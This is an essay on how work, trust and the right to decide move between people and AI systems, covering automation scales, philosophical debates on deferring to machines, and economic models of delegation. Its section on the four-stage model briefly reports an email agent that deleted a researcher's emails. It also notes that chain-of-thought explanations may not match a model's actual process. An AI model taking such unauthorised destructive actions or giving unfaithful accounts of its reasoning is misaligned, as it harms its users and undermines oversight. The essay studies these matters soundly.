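# How cognitive work and epistemic authority move between people and AI systems

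## What can pass from people to machines: tasks, trust and the right to decide

People have long used machines to measure, calculate and keep records. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now also summarise evidence, suggest diagnoses, recommend decisions and carry them out. Some people check every output, others accept it as the answer, and some institutions let it take effect without human review. Engineers study this change as automation, which concerns who does the work of thinking. Philosophers study it as a matter of epistemic authority, meaning whose judgement people believe, and economists and lawyers study who has the right to decide. These three questions are separate, but their answers often change together, which makes them easy to confuse.

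### One scan and the terms it needs

In a hypothetical hospital, software analyses each chest scan before a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, opens it. The software marks a spot on one patient's lung as probably cancerous. The radiologist, who tends to trust the software, looks at the scan and writes the finding into a report. Only the radiologist may sign the report, and the treating doctors act only on signed reports.

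Cognitive labour is the work of gathering information, analysing it, choosing between options and checking the result. In this hospital the software does much of the analysis, while the radiologist chooses the finding and does any checking. Delegation means handing a task or decision to someone or something else, and people can delegate very different parts of cognitive labour. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, gives the example of two people who each use an AI system ten times, one to polish language and the other to generate a core argument, a difference that a count of uses would not show.

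Epistemic authority is superior knowledge of a subject that gives others reason to accept one's judgement on it. In *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Jäger (2022) describes it as relative to a subject and a time. A virologist has authority on viruses but not on plumbing, and can lose that authority later. The advantage in knowledge must also be substantial, so someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

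Philosophers disagree about whether the superiority must be real. Some accounts that Jäger reviews require only that others believe in it, some require actual superiority, and some require both. The radiologist may believe the software because it finds more tumours, or because the vendor quoted impressive figures from other scanners and other patients. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases, so people's belief in a machine does not show that the belief is justified.

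Scholars also disagree about whether a machine can hold epistemic authority at all. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) contrasts the view that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons with the view that it need only be reliable and in a better epistemic position. Some diagnostic systems would qualify on the second view. Jäger accepts that people speak of instruments as having authority, but considers the authority of persons more basic because instruments are products of human inquiry. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that, in practice, many people grant epistemic authority to a calculator instead of relying on their own sums, and many now do the same with generative AI when summarising patient consultations or assessing job applications.

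Deference is accepting another's judgement because it is theirs, without settling the question for oneself. It comes in degrees. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reviews research describing users whose stance towards AI ranges from instrumental reliance to near-total deference. Philosophers call it preemption when an authority's judgement entirely replaces one's own reasons. A radiologist defers to the software if she signs after a glance, but not if she studies the spot and reaches the same conclusion herself, although the signed report may be identical in both cases.

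Delegation and deference can occur without each other. A radiologist can delegate the measurement of a tumour to software and then measure it again by hand. Another radiologist may defer to the software all day without ever having chosen to delegate anything, because the hospital installed it.

Standing is the right, recognised by a rule or institution, to issue a judgement that others must treat as settled. In the hospital it takes the form of a signature. A signed report with a mistake in it still directs the patient's treatment until someone entitled to amend it does so, so standing does not depend on being right. Institutions often try to give standing to those who know most. Jäger's example is the head of a fire department, who has the power to command because of superior knowledge about fires and rescue. But standing and knowledge do not always go together. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated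 Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes companies in which many people and systems help to form a judgement, but only a few roles have permission to commit the organisation. An executive can therefore authorise a commitment without having properly examined the analysis behind it.

Real authority is actual control over how a decision comes out. The economists Aghion and Tirole introduced the term in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), contrasting it with formal authority, which is the right to decide. Their typical case is a superior who knows too little to overrule a subordinate and so rubber-stamps the proposal. A radiologist with a long queue and no time to look closely is in much the same position when she signs a report whose conclusion comes from AI software.

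### How work, belief and standing come apart

A machine can complete a task without anyone trusting the result. For example, a translator might receive a machine draft of a contract, distrust it and translate the contract again from the original. The machine has done the whole task, but its interpretation of the contract has not affected the final translation, even though the employer may record the job as done with AI.

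Belief without standing, where people trust an AI system that has no authority to decide, is probably the most familiar combination. A homeowner asks a chatbot whether a new extension needs planning permission, believes the answer and starts to build. The answer does not bind the planning office, and the homeowner has no permit.

A machine can also have standing to make decisions that a person may reverse. Suppose a bank's rules let software refuse small loans. A refusal takes effect without anyone's signature and binds the applicant unless a loan officer reviews the case and overturns it. Similarly, a lower court's judgement binds the parties until a higher court sets it aside. Who has real authority at the bank depends on how many applicants ask for a review and how carefully the loan officers examine the cases, neither of which is in the rules.

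Judgement can pass from a person to an AI system even when the person still does most of the work. Ru distinguishes executing a step from governing the activity, which means setting the goal, the criteria, the next step and the stopping point. One person may let an AI system retrieve, draft and calculate but still govern the whole activity. Another may do most of the steps by hand but accept the system's framing of the problem and its standard for a good answer. Ru offers this as a framework for researchers to test and does not measure how common either pattern is. Still, the distinction is a reason to distrust any measure that only counts who performed the steps.

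### The engineers' vocabulary: lists, levels and stages

Engineers began with the division of labour. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on human factors in air navigation and traffic control in the United States, and one chapter compared people with the machines of the day. Fitts and his co-authors judged people better at six things:

- detecting very faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
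- improvising
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning from cases to general principles
- exercising judgement

They judged machines better at five:

- responding quickly and applying force smoothly
- repeating routine tasks
- holding information briefly and then erasing it
- computing and other deductive reasoning
- doing many things at once

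Later engineers read Fitts's list as a rule to automate whatever machines do better. Fitts and his colleagues had warned that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do. The warning has held up better than the list, which ranked people above machines at perceiving patterns. Lange cites research in which AI systems do this kind of work, analysing X-rays and other scans, faster than doctors and in some cases more accurately.

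The 1951 report also discussed who should decide, but mostly as a question between people. It argued that the best-informed person should make the decision, so pilots should decide about their own aircraft and ground controllers should plan the flow of traffic. It described people as poor monitors of automatic equipment and proposed that equipment monitor people instead, for instance by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Such a device would take authority over that one decision away from the controller, but the report discussed it purely as a safety measure.

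By the 1970s computers had made it possible to divide work between people and machines more finely. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots were out of reach, and controlling every movement from the surface was slow and clumsy, so engineers wanted a computer to handle parts of the job under a human supervisor. The report is best known for its scale of ten levels of automation. At the bottom, the person does the whole job. Around the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it. At the top, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the person.

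Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken these descriptions. Even so, the scale has led to many others. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the line from the 1978 levels through the industry's levels of driving automation to a current scheme for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. That scheme names each level after the user's remaining role, such as operator, collaborator, consultant or approver. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a different scale, with levels named after the AI's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert, agent. "Consultant" therefore means the human on one scale and the AI on the other, so anyone who sees the word in a product description needs to know which scale the writer is using.

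A single scale of automation cannot describe a system that gathers information automatically but leaves every choice to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a low or a high degree, so a system is described by its level of automation at each one.

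Comparing the scan-reading software with a personal AI agent that can access an email account shows the difference. One such agent, OpenClaw, deleted the emails of an AI safety researcher at Meta. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways people's dealings with agents go wrong, cites the incident.

| Stage | Scan-reading software | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Receives the image from the scanner | Opens the inbox and retrieves messages |
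| Analysing it | Marks suspicious spots | Sorts messages by sender, topic and urgency |
| Choosing | Suggests a finding; the radiologist chooses | Selects messages to answer, file or delete |
| Acting | Nothing; the radiologist signs | Sends, files or deletes |

An email agent that runs unattended is highly automated at all four stages, so the deletion was an automated action following an automated choice. Classifying it this way does not establish whether the agent had permission to delete anything, or whether its owner had good reason to rely on its sorting.

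*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) credits the four-stage model with shaping decades of research and sums up the model's question as "what should the machine do?" The model doesn't cover questions about belief and standing. Suppose two hospitals have the same software, screens and rule about signatures. In one, the radiologists form their own view before they look at the software's marks, and often reject them. In the other, they sign whatever appears. Both hospitals have the same profile across the four stages, even though the radiologists control the diagnosis only in the first.

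The levels of automation come closer to describing the right to decide, because several of them mention approval or a chance to stop the machine, but they only record what the equipment permits a person to do. Someone may press an approval button after careful review or out of habit, and the button does not identify who answers for the result. More automation also need not mean less human control, although the 1978 ladder suggests that it does. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing* cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argued in 2020 that designers should aim for high levels of both automation and human control.

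### How authority returns to people

Work, belief and standing can all move back towards people, by different routes. Work returns to people when a system is withdrawn. The design-software company Figma, another case from the sources of *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, disabled an AI design feature that appeared to copy Apple's Weather app. Designers who had used the feature for first drafts then had to make the drafts themselves or find another tool.

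People can resume deciding for themselves what to believe while still giving tasks to AI. Ru describes a person who encounters a serious error and afterwards uses AI as much as before, but now checks the sources, makes an independent comparison and draws the final conclusion without it. A usage log would show little change. Learning can have a similar effect. Jäger observes that a layperson may acquire the relevant competence and take over from the authority.

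A rule can quickly restore people's formal right to decide. A hospital that had let software clear normal scans on its own could start requiring a radiologist's signature on every scan the next day. The radiologists' real authority may take longer to return, because they need the time and skill to disagree with the software. Fitts and his co-authors already worried that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some of their skill in manual control, and that a monitor who had not followed the traffic could not take over sensibly in an emergency. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) supports part of this concern with an experiment in which people worked with a computer on a changing control task at various levels of automation. When the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well. The effect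 may differ in size for reading scans, which is a different kind of work, but the experiment shows that handing a task back does not by itself restore the performance people would have had if they had kept doing it.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Philosophical arguments address when a person has good reason to defer to a machine, not how often people do. Formal models show how work and decision rights would be divided under certain assumptions about costs, knowledge and incentives. To find out whether a machine's answer changes a person's, researchers need experiments that compare people who saw the answer with people who did not. Experiments with professionals test whether training and responsibility alter the result. Histories of particular fields, such as umpiring in tennis, cover years instead of minutes and can reveal whether work, belief or standing moved first, but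 they seldom isolate the cause. Usage records from AI companies show what people ask for at a very large scale, but much less about what they do with the reply. Surveys record what people say they trust, which may differ from what they rely on when busy. Legal rules identify who has standing, but an institution has to examine its own decisions to learn whether the person who signs ever disagrees with the machine.

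## Philosophical arguments about deferring to a machine

### Believing what one cannot check

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read the studies. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose an expert has good reasons for a claim and a layperson has none. Hardwig holds that the layperson can rationally believe the claim if she has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for it, even if she could never do the research herself, assess its results or understand them. Her reasons are about the expert, for example that he has studied the matter long and systematically.

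Hardwig argues that trying to investigate all of one's own beliefs would be worse than deferring to experts. Nobody has the time or talent to do it, so someone who tried would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient who asks several doctors to recommend a cardiologist is still relying on those doctors. Hardwig concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself. In his view, even a patient who receives conflicting medical opinions should not read up on the illness and then make her own diagnosis.

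One step in this argument is hard to apply to machines. Hardwig says that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. A patient's trust in a doctor can lead back to the researchers who ran a clinical trial. The developers of scan-reading software know how they tested it, but they have never seen the patient's scan, and it is unclear whether the software has reasons at all. The radiologist knows how often the software has been right, but for Hardwig that would be evidence about the source, not about the tumour. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that people depend on experts but rejects the claim that laypeople have no evidence for their beliefs. If a reliable source's word is itself evidence, a machine's output can be evidence too, and the chain need not end with a person.

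### Preemption and the track-record argument

Hardwig says little about what a person should do with the evidence she already has. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave a strict answer in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Under her preemption condition, an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where p is the claim in question. Under a companion condition, the person would have had the same reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed that instead.

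According to Anne Baril's review of the book, Zagzebski modelled the condition on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Raz holds that a legitimate order replaces a person's own reasons for acting because she will do better by following it than by deciding for herself. In Zagzebski's version, deferring is justified when a person conscientiously judges that it is more likely than her own thinking to give her a belief that will survive careful reflection. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation systems as authorities in this sense, so her account could also apply to AI.

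Some philosophers accept preemption but not this defence of it. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren argues that Zagzebski overlooks important differences between authority over action and authority over belief. One difference is that a driver can obey a police officer's signal while still thinking the other road was clear, but nobody can accept an expert's belief while still believing the opposite. Keren's later paper, *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025), discusses a tension within deference, which arises because people must use their own evidence to identify an authority before they can believe anything on its authority. A radiologist who plans to set her own reasons aside and defer to software still has to judge whether the software's test results justify doing so.

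The main argument for preemption is the track-record argument. It holds that if a source is more reliable than the person consulting it, she has the best chance of being right if she adopts its judgement, because any compromise with her own opinion will make her less accurate. Popowicz illustrates this in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice* with credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. An authority has a credence of 0.78 in a claim that a layperson leans against. If she gives her own reasons any weight, her credence will end up below 0.78, even though the authority is assumed to be more likely to have the right figure.

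### A machine that is right 90% of the time

Suppose a machine answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent, so the person is equally likely to be wrong whether the machine is right or wrong. There are four possible outcomes for each question.

| Machine | Person | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63% |
| Right | Wrong | 27% |
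| Wrong | Right | 7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3% |

The person and the machine disagree on 34% of questions. The machine is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements and the person in the other 7. If she always defers, she scores 90%. If she tries to strike a balance by siding with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she scores 80%, made up of the 63% on which both are right, 13.5% from the machine's answers and 3.5% from her own. That is better than the 70% she scores alone, but her error rate is twice what it would be if she always deferred.

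She can do better than always deferring if she can tell when she knows something the machine does not. Suppose that in a tenth of the disagreements, or 3.4% of all questions, she has evidence the machine lacked and is right 60% of the time. Deferring on those questions would add 1.36 percentage points to her score, while overriding adds 2.04, so overriding raises her total from 90% to about 90.7%.

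On yes-or-no questions, overriding the machine improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the cases she overrides. Across all disagreements she is right only about 21% of the time, so she has to choose her exceptions well. If she also overrides in another tenth of the disagreements, on hunches no better than her usual judgement in the remaining cases, she loses more than three times the accuracy that her good overrides gained, and her overall accuracy falls to about 88.4%.

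The same figures show a weakness in the track-record argument. When the person and the machine agree, their answer is right about 95% of the time. When they disagree, the machine's answer is right about 79% of the time. Someone who completely discards her own judgement would be 90% confident in both cases. She would pick the best available answer but be too confident in it after a disagreement and not confident enough after an agreement. The difference could matter to a radiologist deciding whether to ask for a second reading.

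Jäger had already criticised preemption on related grounds in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), arguing that it gives problematic results when a person and an authority hold the same belief. Jennifer Lackey goes further in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*. She argues that people should have no general policy of always adding an authority's reasons to their own, or of always replacing their own with the authority's, even if the policy covers only cases of agreement or only cases of disagreement.

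All of this assumes that the person's errors are independent of the machine's, which they may not be. If the person were wrong on every question that the machine gets wrong, the two would disagree on only 20% of questions, and the machine would be right whenever they disagreed. Agreement would then be no reason for extra confidence, and she should never override the machine. Real cases probably lie in between. A radiologist who looks at the software's marks before forming her own view is more likely to make the same errors as the software, so her agreement with it is weaker evidence that the shared answer is right.

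### Evidence that the machine did not have

Popowicz points out that consulting a physicist differs from consulting a family doctor, though both may know far more than the person consulting them. A layperson who asks Peter Higgs about subatomic particles has nothing relevant to contribute, whereas a patient knows how her symptoms feel and whether she would prefer a shorter life of higher quality to a longer one. A rule that made her ignore what she knows would make the diagnosis worse, and the choice of treatment depends partly on her values.

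Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann proposed a qualified version of preemption that allows for some of this. Hexsel defends a slightly narrower form in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. On this view, an authority's judgement displaces only evidence from the authority's own field, and only if the layperson has no reason to think the authority ignored it. Suppose the radiologist knows that the patient had a biopsy last month, which may have left a mark on the lung, and that the software received only the image. She may take the biopsy into account, but she may not give extra weight to the shape of the spot, which the software has already analysed.

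Lackey objects that a person could do better than this by adopting all of an authority's views except when she knows, or is certain, that the authority is wrong. Hexsel replies that an expert's disagreement usually undermines a layperson's claim to know, and that laypeople are often certain of things that are false. This reply is persuasive for laypeople but weaker for a radiologist, who is an expert herself and may have learned from experience which of her strong convictions turn out to be right.

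In Lackey's most disturbing objection, a gynaecologist assaults a patient and assures her that the procedure is standard practice. If his word displaced all of her medical reasons for doubt, she would have to believe him. Hexsel answers that preemption applies to what an authority actually believes, and this doctor is lying. His behaviour has also given the patient good reason not to assume he believes what he says.

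This answer is harder to apply to AI. If a company secretly configures a medical chatbot to favour its own products, the chatbot may show no suspicious behaviour, and it is unclear what its "actual belief" would be. Users would need to know whether they are using the same system that earned the good record.

### Lange's total evidence view

Lange applies the debate to AI, using the term "AI preemptionism" for preemption by a recognised artificial authority. He explains that the view is appealing because some narrow systems do not tire, give reproducible results and can improve faster than a human expert can learn. But he rejects it, arguing that three familiar objections to preemption are more serious when the authority is a machine.

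One problem with deferring to a machine is that authorities do not consider everything. A system with an impressive record can seem infallible, so users may assume that its output already reflects what they know. Qualified preemption addresses this by letting people use evidence that they have reason to think the machine did not use, but this helps only those who think to ask what evidence it used.

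Another objection is that people can become trapped in a community with bad authorities. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because it can shape what users see without their noticing, and because it lacks the hesitation and self-doubt that might alert them to a problem. This worry is serious, but it also counts against Lange's own position, because a person who weighs all of her evidence gains little if the same system selected most of it.

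The last objection is that preemption cuts people off from the reasons for their own beliefs. A doctor who accepts an unexplained diagnosis gives up her own medical reasoning and gets none in return. Zagzebski replies, as Popowicz reports, that people sometimes have to choose between having more true beliefs and having beliefs that reflect all of their reasons, and that they should then choose truth. That seems right for someone who only needs to know whether a mushroom is poisonous. But a doctor who must explain a treatment and adjust it when circumstances change also needs to know the reasons for it.

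Lange proposes replacing preemption with a total evidence view, on which an AI system's output is one strong reason alongside the user's other reasons. Under the rule he bases on this view, the user defers unless at least one of four conditions holds, in which case the user withholds or reconsiders deference. The table compares these conditions with what qualified preemption implies.

| Lange's condition for withholding deference | Qualified preemption in Hexsel's form |
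|---|---|
| The question is outside the system's validated domain | An authority's judgement carries special weight only in its own domain |
| There are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors | The user may no longer have good reason to regard the source as expert |
| A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees | The rule covers one authority at a time and does not settle the conflict |
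| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | Evidence still counts if the user has reason to think the source ignored it |

The two views would lead to nearly the same decisions. They differ most clearly when authorities conflict, in which case Lange tells the user to stop and reconsider. A hospital that recorded only which answers its radiologists accepted would struggle to tell which view they followed.

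The views could still differ over how confident the radiologist should be. Lange defines his position as combining the machine's output with the user's own reasons, which would allow her to be 79% confident after a disagreement and 95% confident after an agreement. But his rule ends with "otherwise, U defers" and gives no method for combining them. If the software has already analysed the shape of a spot, a radiologist who adds the shape as a further reason may also count the same evidence twice. Her own reading is useful to the extent that she might catch the software's errors, and a hospital can test whether she does.

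Lange claims that his view gives experts a reason to stay mentally engaged, which might slow the loss of skill, although only evidence from practice can show whether it does. He also claims that it supports human oversight on grounds of accuracy alone, because somebody has to notice when one of the four conditions applies. That case for oversight is only as strong as the overseer's ability to notice them. In the earlier example, the person who overrode the machine on hunches was also overseeing it, and made the results worse.

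Lange thinks few current systems easily meet the standard for deference, which requires sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to detect failures. He counts narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation among those that come close. Most of the requirements concern testing and monitoring, so a more capable model does not automatically meet them.

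### Whether an AI system can be an authority at all

The philosopher Rico Hauswald has argued that AI systems can be epistemic authorities. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) describes the dilemma he starts from. On the standard view, an authority must know or understand a subject, and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, seem to have no beliefs and therefore no knowledge. Yet people relate to these systems much as they relate to human experts. One could resolve the dilemma by denying that LLMs are authorities, granting that they have beliefs, or redefining authority.

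Hauswald redefines deferring to a model as treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to justify adopting the belief they suggest. The outputs must also be reliably related to the facts. His earlier paper, *Epistemic Deference*, rejects Zagzebski's preemption, the view that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons, and argues that laypeople have to be active and critical even towards human authorities. One can therefore call a machine an authority without letting it replace one's own reasons.

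In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) objects that Hauswald's new definition of authority is too broad. Tree rings reliably indicate a tree's age, so they would count as an authority. Zagzebski, who accepts thermometers as authorities, might accept tree rings too. A defender of Hauswald could also require an authority to answer questions across a whole field, which would exclude tree rings and include many chatbots.

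Bell's more important criticism is that redefining the word does not help anyone decide which system to trust. He suggests treating an AI system as if it were a human witness or adviser, while checking whether the differences between the system and a human matter to the question. Someone choosing between two systems can then ask, as she would about two experts, how accurate each has been, whether other authorities agree and what biases each might have. This advice is useful, though agreement between two AI systems trained on similar data may be weaker evidence than it appears.

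Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot be experts, however accurate their predictions, because expertise requires understanding and certain intellectual abilities that these systems lack. They think a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. In the hospital, the treating doctors would then owe their trust to the radiologist working with the software. A radiologist who signs whatever the software produces probably would not qualify, since she adds no understanding of her own.

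Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to a similar attack on comparisons between AI and experts in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*. They say the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority, not that it is an expert, though they see no reason why something could not be both a scientific instrument and an expert. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine at the University of Zurich summarises the paper by Ferrario and colleagues as allowing AI a weak form of authority in certain contexts.

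The track-record argument depends only on reliability, so a machine's lack of understanding does not refute it. Understanding matters more when a case is unlike those in the tests. A radiologist who understands why tumours look as they do can reason about a kind of scan she has never seen, whereas success on ordinary scans is weak evidence of how software will perform on an unfamiliar one. The objection is therefore a good reason to defer to a system only in the conditions its tests covered.

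The first of Mizrahi's two arguments against the authority of language models is that they are "bullshit machines". Bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's sense, is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Hauswald responded with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is fair. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people rely on it because somebody has checked it. A language model's indifference to truth is a reason to demand similar checks, but it is a poor reason to ignore the results if the model passes.

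Mizrahi's second argument is that a language model cannot take responsibility for what it produces, and so does not deserve the respect due to an authority. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue, less restrictively, that a machine's assertions can justify belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. A hospital could meet this condition by accepting responsibility for its software's findings, but that would not satisfy Mizrahi, because the software itself still could not take responsibility.

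An accountable source can be less accurate than an unaccountable one. If a fully accountable doctor is right 70% of the time and an unaccountable machine is right 90% of the time, the machine is the better guide on a simple question of fact. It is sensible to look for accountability when no good test results exist, because people who must answer for errors have a motive to avoid them. Accountability also matters a great deal for standing, because a patient harmed by a wrong report needs someone who can correct it and compensate her, whichever source was more likely to be right.

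### Opacity when reliability is known

Many AI systems are opaque, meaning that even specialists cannot fully follow how they reach a particular result. Lange considers this worse than the opacity of human experts, whose colleagues share enough of their standards and methods to reconstruct much of their reasoning. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even in science done entirely by people. Hardwig's layperson cannot follow the expert's reasoning either, so requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system may set an unusually high standard.

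*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* draws on the philosopher Alex London's argument that doctors often prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works. They rely on good clinical studies showing that it helps a certain kind of patient under certain conditions. Studies of the same quality could justify using an AI system that nobody can explain.

This is a strong answer to the question of whether to use a system at all. It is less complete for a single case, because a reliability figure is an average. Software that is right 90% of the time overall may do much worse on patients with scarred lungs. To apply Lange's fourth condition, the radiologist also needs some idea of what information the software used, but not a full account of its calculations. It may be enough to know that the software received this image and nothing about last month's biopsy, and which kinds of patients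 were in the tests.

### When the machine shows its reasoning

Lange's picture of a machine that gives an answer without visible reasoning no longer fits many language models. These models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and users often see the steps or a summary of them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, by Oliver Lack and colleagues, argues that this display can encourage users to defer to the model for bad reasons. The steps can make answers more accurate, but research has found that they do not always match the process that produced the answer.

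Lack and colleagues argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system appear to think. This alone does not make people defer to it, since they would not trust every thinking person to calculate a drug dose. Users must also regard the system as superior, which they may do because machines have a reputation for objectivity and because researchers and companies have often claimed that AI outperforms clinicians. Together, these beliefs lead people to credit a model with greater understanding than their own. In one study the paper cites, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that the model must know something they did not.

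The paper also warns of a fallacy of composition, in which people infer broad competence from success at one task. Someone who has seen a model detect pneumonia on chest scans may trust it with rare diseases that nobody has tested it on. This inference is often reasonable about people, because the abilities behind one skill tend to support others. Users may draw the same inference about a model that appears to reason like a person, and then defer to it outside its validated domain.

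The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment of its own. It states that a visible chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference and describes the evidence from general use as largely anecdotal.

One objection is that visible steps could help users find mistakes. If the chain of thought includes the statement that the patient has had no recent procedures, the radiologist can see at once that it is wrong. Lack and colleagues reply that a faithful explanation can accompany an incorrect answer, and that there is no evidence that such explanations lead people to reject wrong answers. They recommend discouraging the practice of asking models to explain their outputs to users.

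That recommendation seems too broad. A user who can check every line of a calculation is no longer deferring to the model, so she does not need to know whether the lines match its internal process. The steps cannot replace test results for a user who is unable to check them.

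## Models of who should do the work and who should decide

People adjust their effort to the machine they work with. A radiologist who expects the software to be right may look less closely, and a student with a good chatbot may study less. The track-record argument for deference is based on the assumption that this doesn't happen, so that someone who is right 70% of the time stays that accurate however good the machine is. Economists have built models in which effort does respond to the machine, and in some of them a more accurate machine can leave people worse off. Much of the dispute is about whether the models' assumptions hold in real workplaces and societies.

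### Effort and the right to overrule

Aghion and Tirole modelled rubber-stamping to work out when a superior should give up the right to decide. In their model, a superior and a subordinate look for a project worth carrying out. Either can find out what the projects are worth, but only by spending effort, and picking one blindly is worse than doing nothing. They prefer different projects, but each gains something from the other's favourite.

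Suppose the superior manages to inform herself half the time. If she keeps the final decision, she picks her own favourite project whenever she is informed, and the subordinate's research is wasted. His expected gain from searching is then only half of what his favourite project is worth to him, so he searches less. If she gives him the decision, he can always act on what he finds. He can still take her suggestion when he finds nothing, so searching gains him less than the full value of his favourite. If her favourite is worth 60% as much to him as his own, his gain from searching rises from 50% to 70% of his favourite's value. Delegation makes him work harder, but it also lets him choose a project she likes less.

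A superior with too many subordinates learns less about each proposal. She approves some projects she would have rejected had she known more, but her subordinates show more initiative because she seldom overrules them. Being overloaded can therefore help or hurt her. The model implies that she should keep decisions on matters she already knows well. It also implies that a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from hers may withhold information, since a better-informed superior would overrule him more often.

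*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) replaces the superior's research with an AI. The AI finds the employer's best option with some probability, at no extra cost, and otherwise finds nothing. A worker can also search, but searching takes effort, and the worker's favourite option may be worth less to the employer than the best one. The employer decides whether the AI or the worker has the final say. The table uses the paper's simplest cost of effort and assumes that the AI has the final say and that the worker's favourite is worth 80% as much to the employer as the best option.

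| How often the AI finds an answer | How often the worker finds an answer | Employer's payoff (best possible = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Never (no AI) | 100% | 80 |
| 25% | 75% | 70 |
| 50% | 50% | 70 |
| 75% | 25% | 80 |
| 90% | 10% | 91 |

An AI that succeeds half the time lowers the employer's payoff from 80 to 70, because the worker searches much less. The AI has to succeed 75% of the time for the employer to do as well as with no AI.

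An employer in this position may prefer a less reliable AI than the best one available. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards options the worker dislikes, so that a worker with the final say searches harder to avoid falling back on them. Neither strategy makes sense if the AI is nearly perfect or if the worker's effort barely responds to it.

These results depend on the employer ignoring the worker's effort. The worker in the table does much less work as the AI improves, but the employer gains nothing from that reduction. A hospital that could give a less busy radiologist more scans to read would also benefit, and would have less reason to want worse software. The cost of effort in the table is also extreme, since it implies that the worker always succeeds without AI.

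The same model shows how someone can keep the right to decide but lose most of the control. Suppose the worker has the final say, the AI finds an answer 90% of the time, and the worker is just as happy with the AI's choice as with their own. The worker then finds an answer in only 10% of cases. In another 9%, neither has an answer. In the remaining 81%, the worker has found nothing and accepts the AI's recommendation, so the AI has real authority in those cases.

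### When a better machine leads to more errors

A simpler calculation shows how the same thing can happen with checking. Suppose checking one of the software's findings costs a hospital $5, an uncaught error costs it $100, and a checker catches 70% of errors. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, checking saves an average of $7 per case (10% × 70% × $100). This is more than the $5 cost of checking, so the hospital checks, and 3% of cases end in an uncaught error.

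If a new version of the software is wrong in only 5% of cases, checking would save 3.5 per case, which is less than it costs. The hospital therefore stops checking, 5% of cases end in error, and patients have worse outcomes than they did with the less accurate version.

| Software's error rate | Saving from checking | Does the hospital check? | Cases ending in error | Total cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
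| 10% | 7.0 | Yes | 3.0% | 8.0 |
| 8% | 5.6 | Yes | 2.4% | 7.4 |
| 7% | 4.9 | No | 7.0% | 7.0 |
| 5% | 3.5 | No | 5.0% | 5.0 |
| 2% | 1.4 | No | 2.0% | 2.0 |

The total cost falls at every step, including the one where errors jump. In general, if whoever decides about checking bears all the costs, better software never raises the total, and accepting more errors can be reasonable if it means less checking. Better software can make the overall outcome worse only if part of the harm falls on someone else. The hospital counts 100 for each uncaught error, but if the full harm, including the patient's, is more than 250, the improvement from 10% to 5% makes the hospital and its patients, taken together, worse off.

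The example also assumes that the hospital knows the software's error rate, checks either every case or none, and responds only to cost. Radiologists might keep checking cases out of professional duty even when stopping would cost less, or they might stop long before that point. Experiments with professionals could test this.

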